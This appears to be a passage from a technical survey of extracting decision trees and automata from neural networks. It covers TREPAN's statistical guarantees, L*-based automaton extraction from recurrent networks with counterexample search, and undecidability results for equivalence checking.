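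The T2 result belongs to "agnostic" learning, which does not assume that any tree matches the network. Craven argues that this framework suits rule extraction better in several respects than those behind the other two results, since people want the best tree of a readable size. But he left open which framework is most appropriate. TREPAN, which chooses one test at a time, has no guarantee like T2's, and Craven also left open what assumptions would make it possible to prove a guarantee for it.

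TREPAN's stopping test does give a statistical assurance, but only for a single leaf. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik tolerated 5% exceptions at a confidence of 95%, for which the formula requires 52 unanimous inputs. The formula is an approximation, and a leaf with exactly 5% exceptions would pass 6.9% of the time. The exact calculation requires 59 inputs. (If a leaf happens to have 1,000 unanimous inputs, one can conclude much more, namely that exceptions make up less than about 0.3%.)

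The assurance about a single leaf does not extend to the whole tree. If all 16 leaves of a tree with 15 splits were bad, and each had a 5% chance of passing the stopping test, the chance that at least one passed would be 56%. TREPAN can also reach its size limit while some leaves still contain a mixture of answers, and the assurance does not cover those leaves. Finally, the inputs used in the test come from TREPAN's own models of the features, which may not match the real data.

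If every leaf had met the 5% tolerance, the trees would have had a fidelity of at least 95% on inputs like those TREPAN generated. Their fidelity on real promoter sequences was 85.7%. Unfinished leaves, unrealistic inputs or both probably explain most of the gap. Running a fresh sample of real inputs through the finished tree and the network gives an estimate of fidelity that avoids these problems and doesn't depend on how TREPAN works.

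### Automata from recurrent networks

Random sampling is a slow way to find counterexamples once the rules are nearly right. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use the network's hidden states to search for them. The hidden state changes after each symbol, much as an automaton moves between states, but a network can have far more states than anyone could list. Their method works as follows:

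1. Run L*, with the network answering the membership queries, until it proposes an automaton.
2. Build a second, cruder automaton by grouping the network's hidden states into regions. At the start there is only one region.
3. Follow strings through both automata, and note which state of the proposed automaton goes with each region.
4. If the proposed automaton and the network give different answers to a string, return that string to L* as a counterexample.
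5. If one region goes with two different states, find an ending that should lead to different answers after the two states, and run the network on both complete strings. Either the proposed automaton is wrong about one of them, which gives a counterexample, or the region needs splitting.
6. Stop when the two automata agree.

The method reads recorded activations but not the weights. It checks every counterexample against the network, so each counterexample is genuine and each state of the final automaton reflects something the network really does. The final agreement between the two automata is weaker evidence. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that both automata are only hypotheses about the network, and they can agree with each other and both be wrong. This happened in one of Weiss and colleagues' experiments, where the method stopped at a two-state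 automaton that matched the network poorly.

It usually did much better. On seven standard test languages, including the one without 000, the method recovered the correct automaton from a trained network in under two seconds each time. A harder test used balanced parentheses mixed with the letters a to z. No finite automaton can handle unlimited nesting, so Weiss and colleagues measured how deep the extracted automata could go after at most 400 seconds. GRU and LSTM are two common designs of recurrent network, and fidelity here is on the training strings:

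| Network | Search with hidden states | Random sampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRU | 99.98% fidelity, depth 8 | 87.12% fidelity, depth 2 |
| LSTM | 99.98% fidelity, depth 8 | 94.19% fidelity, depth 3 |

As with the exceptional pattern, the difference arises because random sampling rarely produces the relevant string. With 28 possible symbols, a random six-symbol string is "((()))" about once in 480 million tries. The search that uses hidden states found this string after 2.1 seconds on its current hypothesis.

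The method also found errors in the networks. One LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The perfect test score is consistent with such errors, because 2,000 correct answers only imply, with 95% confidence, an error rate below about 0.15% on strings of the kind tested, so the network could still misclassify many strings.

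Describing this network was harder than finding its faults. After almost three minutes, L* proposed an automaton with 134 states, which did little better than chance on the training strings, and the next attempt ran out of time. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton describes what the network learned. L* is built to reproduce every irregularity exactly, so it produces huge automata for networks that have learned their task badly.

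The search finds rare disagreements quickly but gives no figure for what it missed. A fresh random sample, taken after the search, would supply that figure.

### Can anything answer an equivalence query exactly?

Comparing two deterministic automata takes only polynomial time, as *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) notes. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), however, Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a probabilistic automaton is equivalent to a recurrent language model with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which gives every string a weight. This holds even if the algorithm can read all the network's weights. Restricting the comparison to a finite set of strings makes the problem decidable, but it can still take exponential time.

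They also prove that no algorithm can always decide whether an automaton accepts some string to which a recurrent network assigns at least a given weight. Checking many rules about recurrent networks means answering a question of this form. An algorithm does exist for checking a rule about an ordinary ReLU network, but it may take very long.

The proof uses networks that can imitate any computer program by storing an unlimited number of digits in a hidden unit. Real networks store a limited number of digits, so they have finitely many hidden states, and a finite automaton can always match them exactly. That automaton may be too large to be useful in practice, since a network with 100 hidden numbers of 32 bits each has up to 2^3,200 states, or about 10^963.

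More recent work mostly offers only the statistical guarantee. The earlier method VPL* learned grammars for nested structures, such as brackets, from recurrent networks, and searched their hidden states for counterexamples. da Silva and Yovine replaced this search with random sampling, so their version needs only yes/no answers and also works on transformers. Their version samples the trees that represent nested structures, so its guarantee applies to random trees, which may look nothing like the text the model receives in use.

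Da Silva and Yovine also noticed that VPL* never queried the network on badly nested strings and assumed it would reject them. VPL* would therefore extract the same grammar from a network that accepts "(()" as from one that rejects it. They tested the network on such strings too. For one transformer trained on balanced brackets, the automaton grew from two states to as many as 53, although the grammar for well-nested strings stayed the same in their tests.

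If the network accepts even one badly nested string, no grammar of this kind describes the network exactly. But if the learner finds no such strings, its queries can't be used to calculate how rare they are, because it chose which strings to try as it went along. Calculating this would require a separate random sample of badly nested strings.
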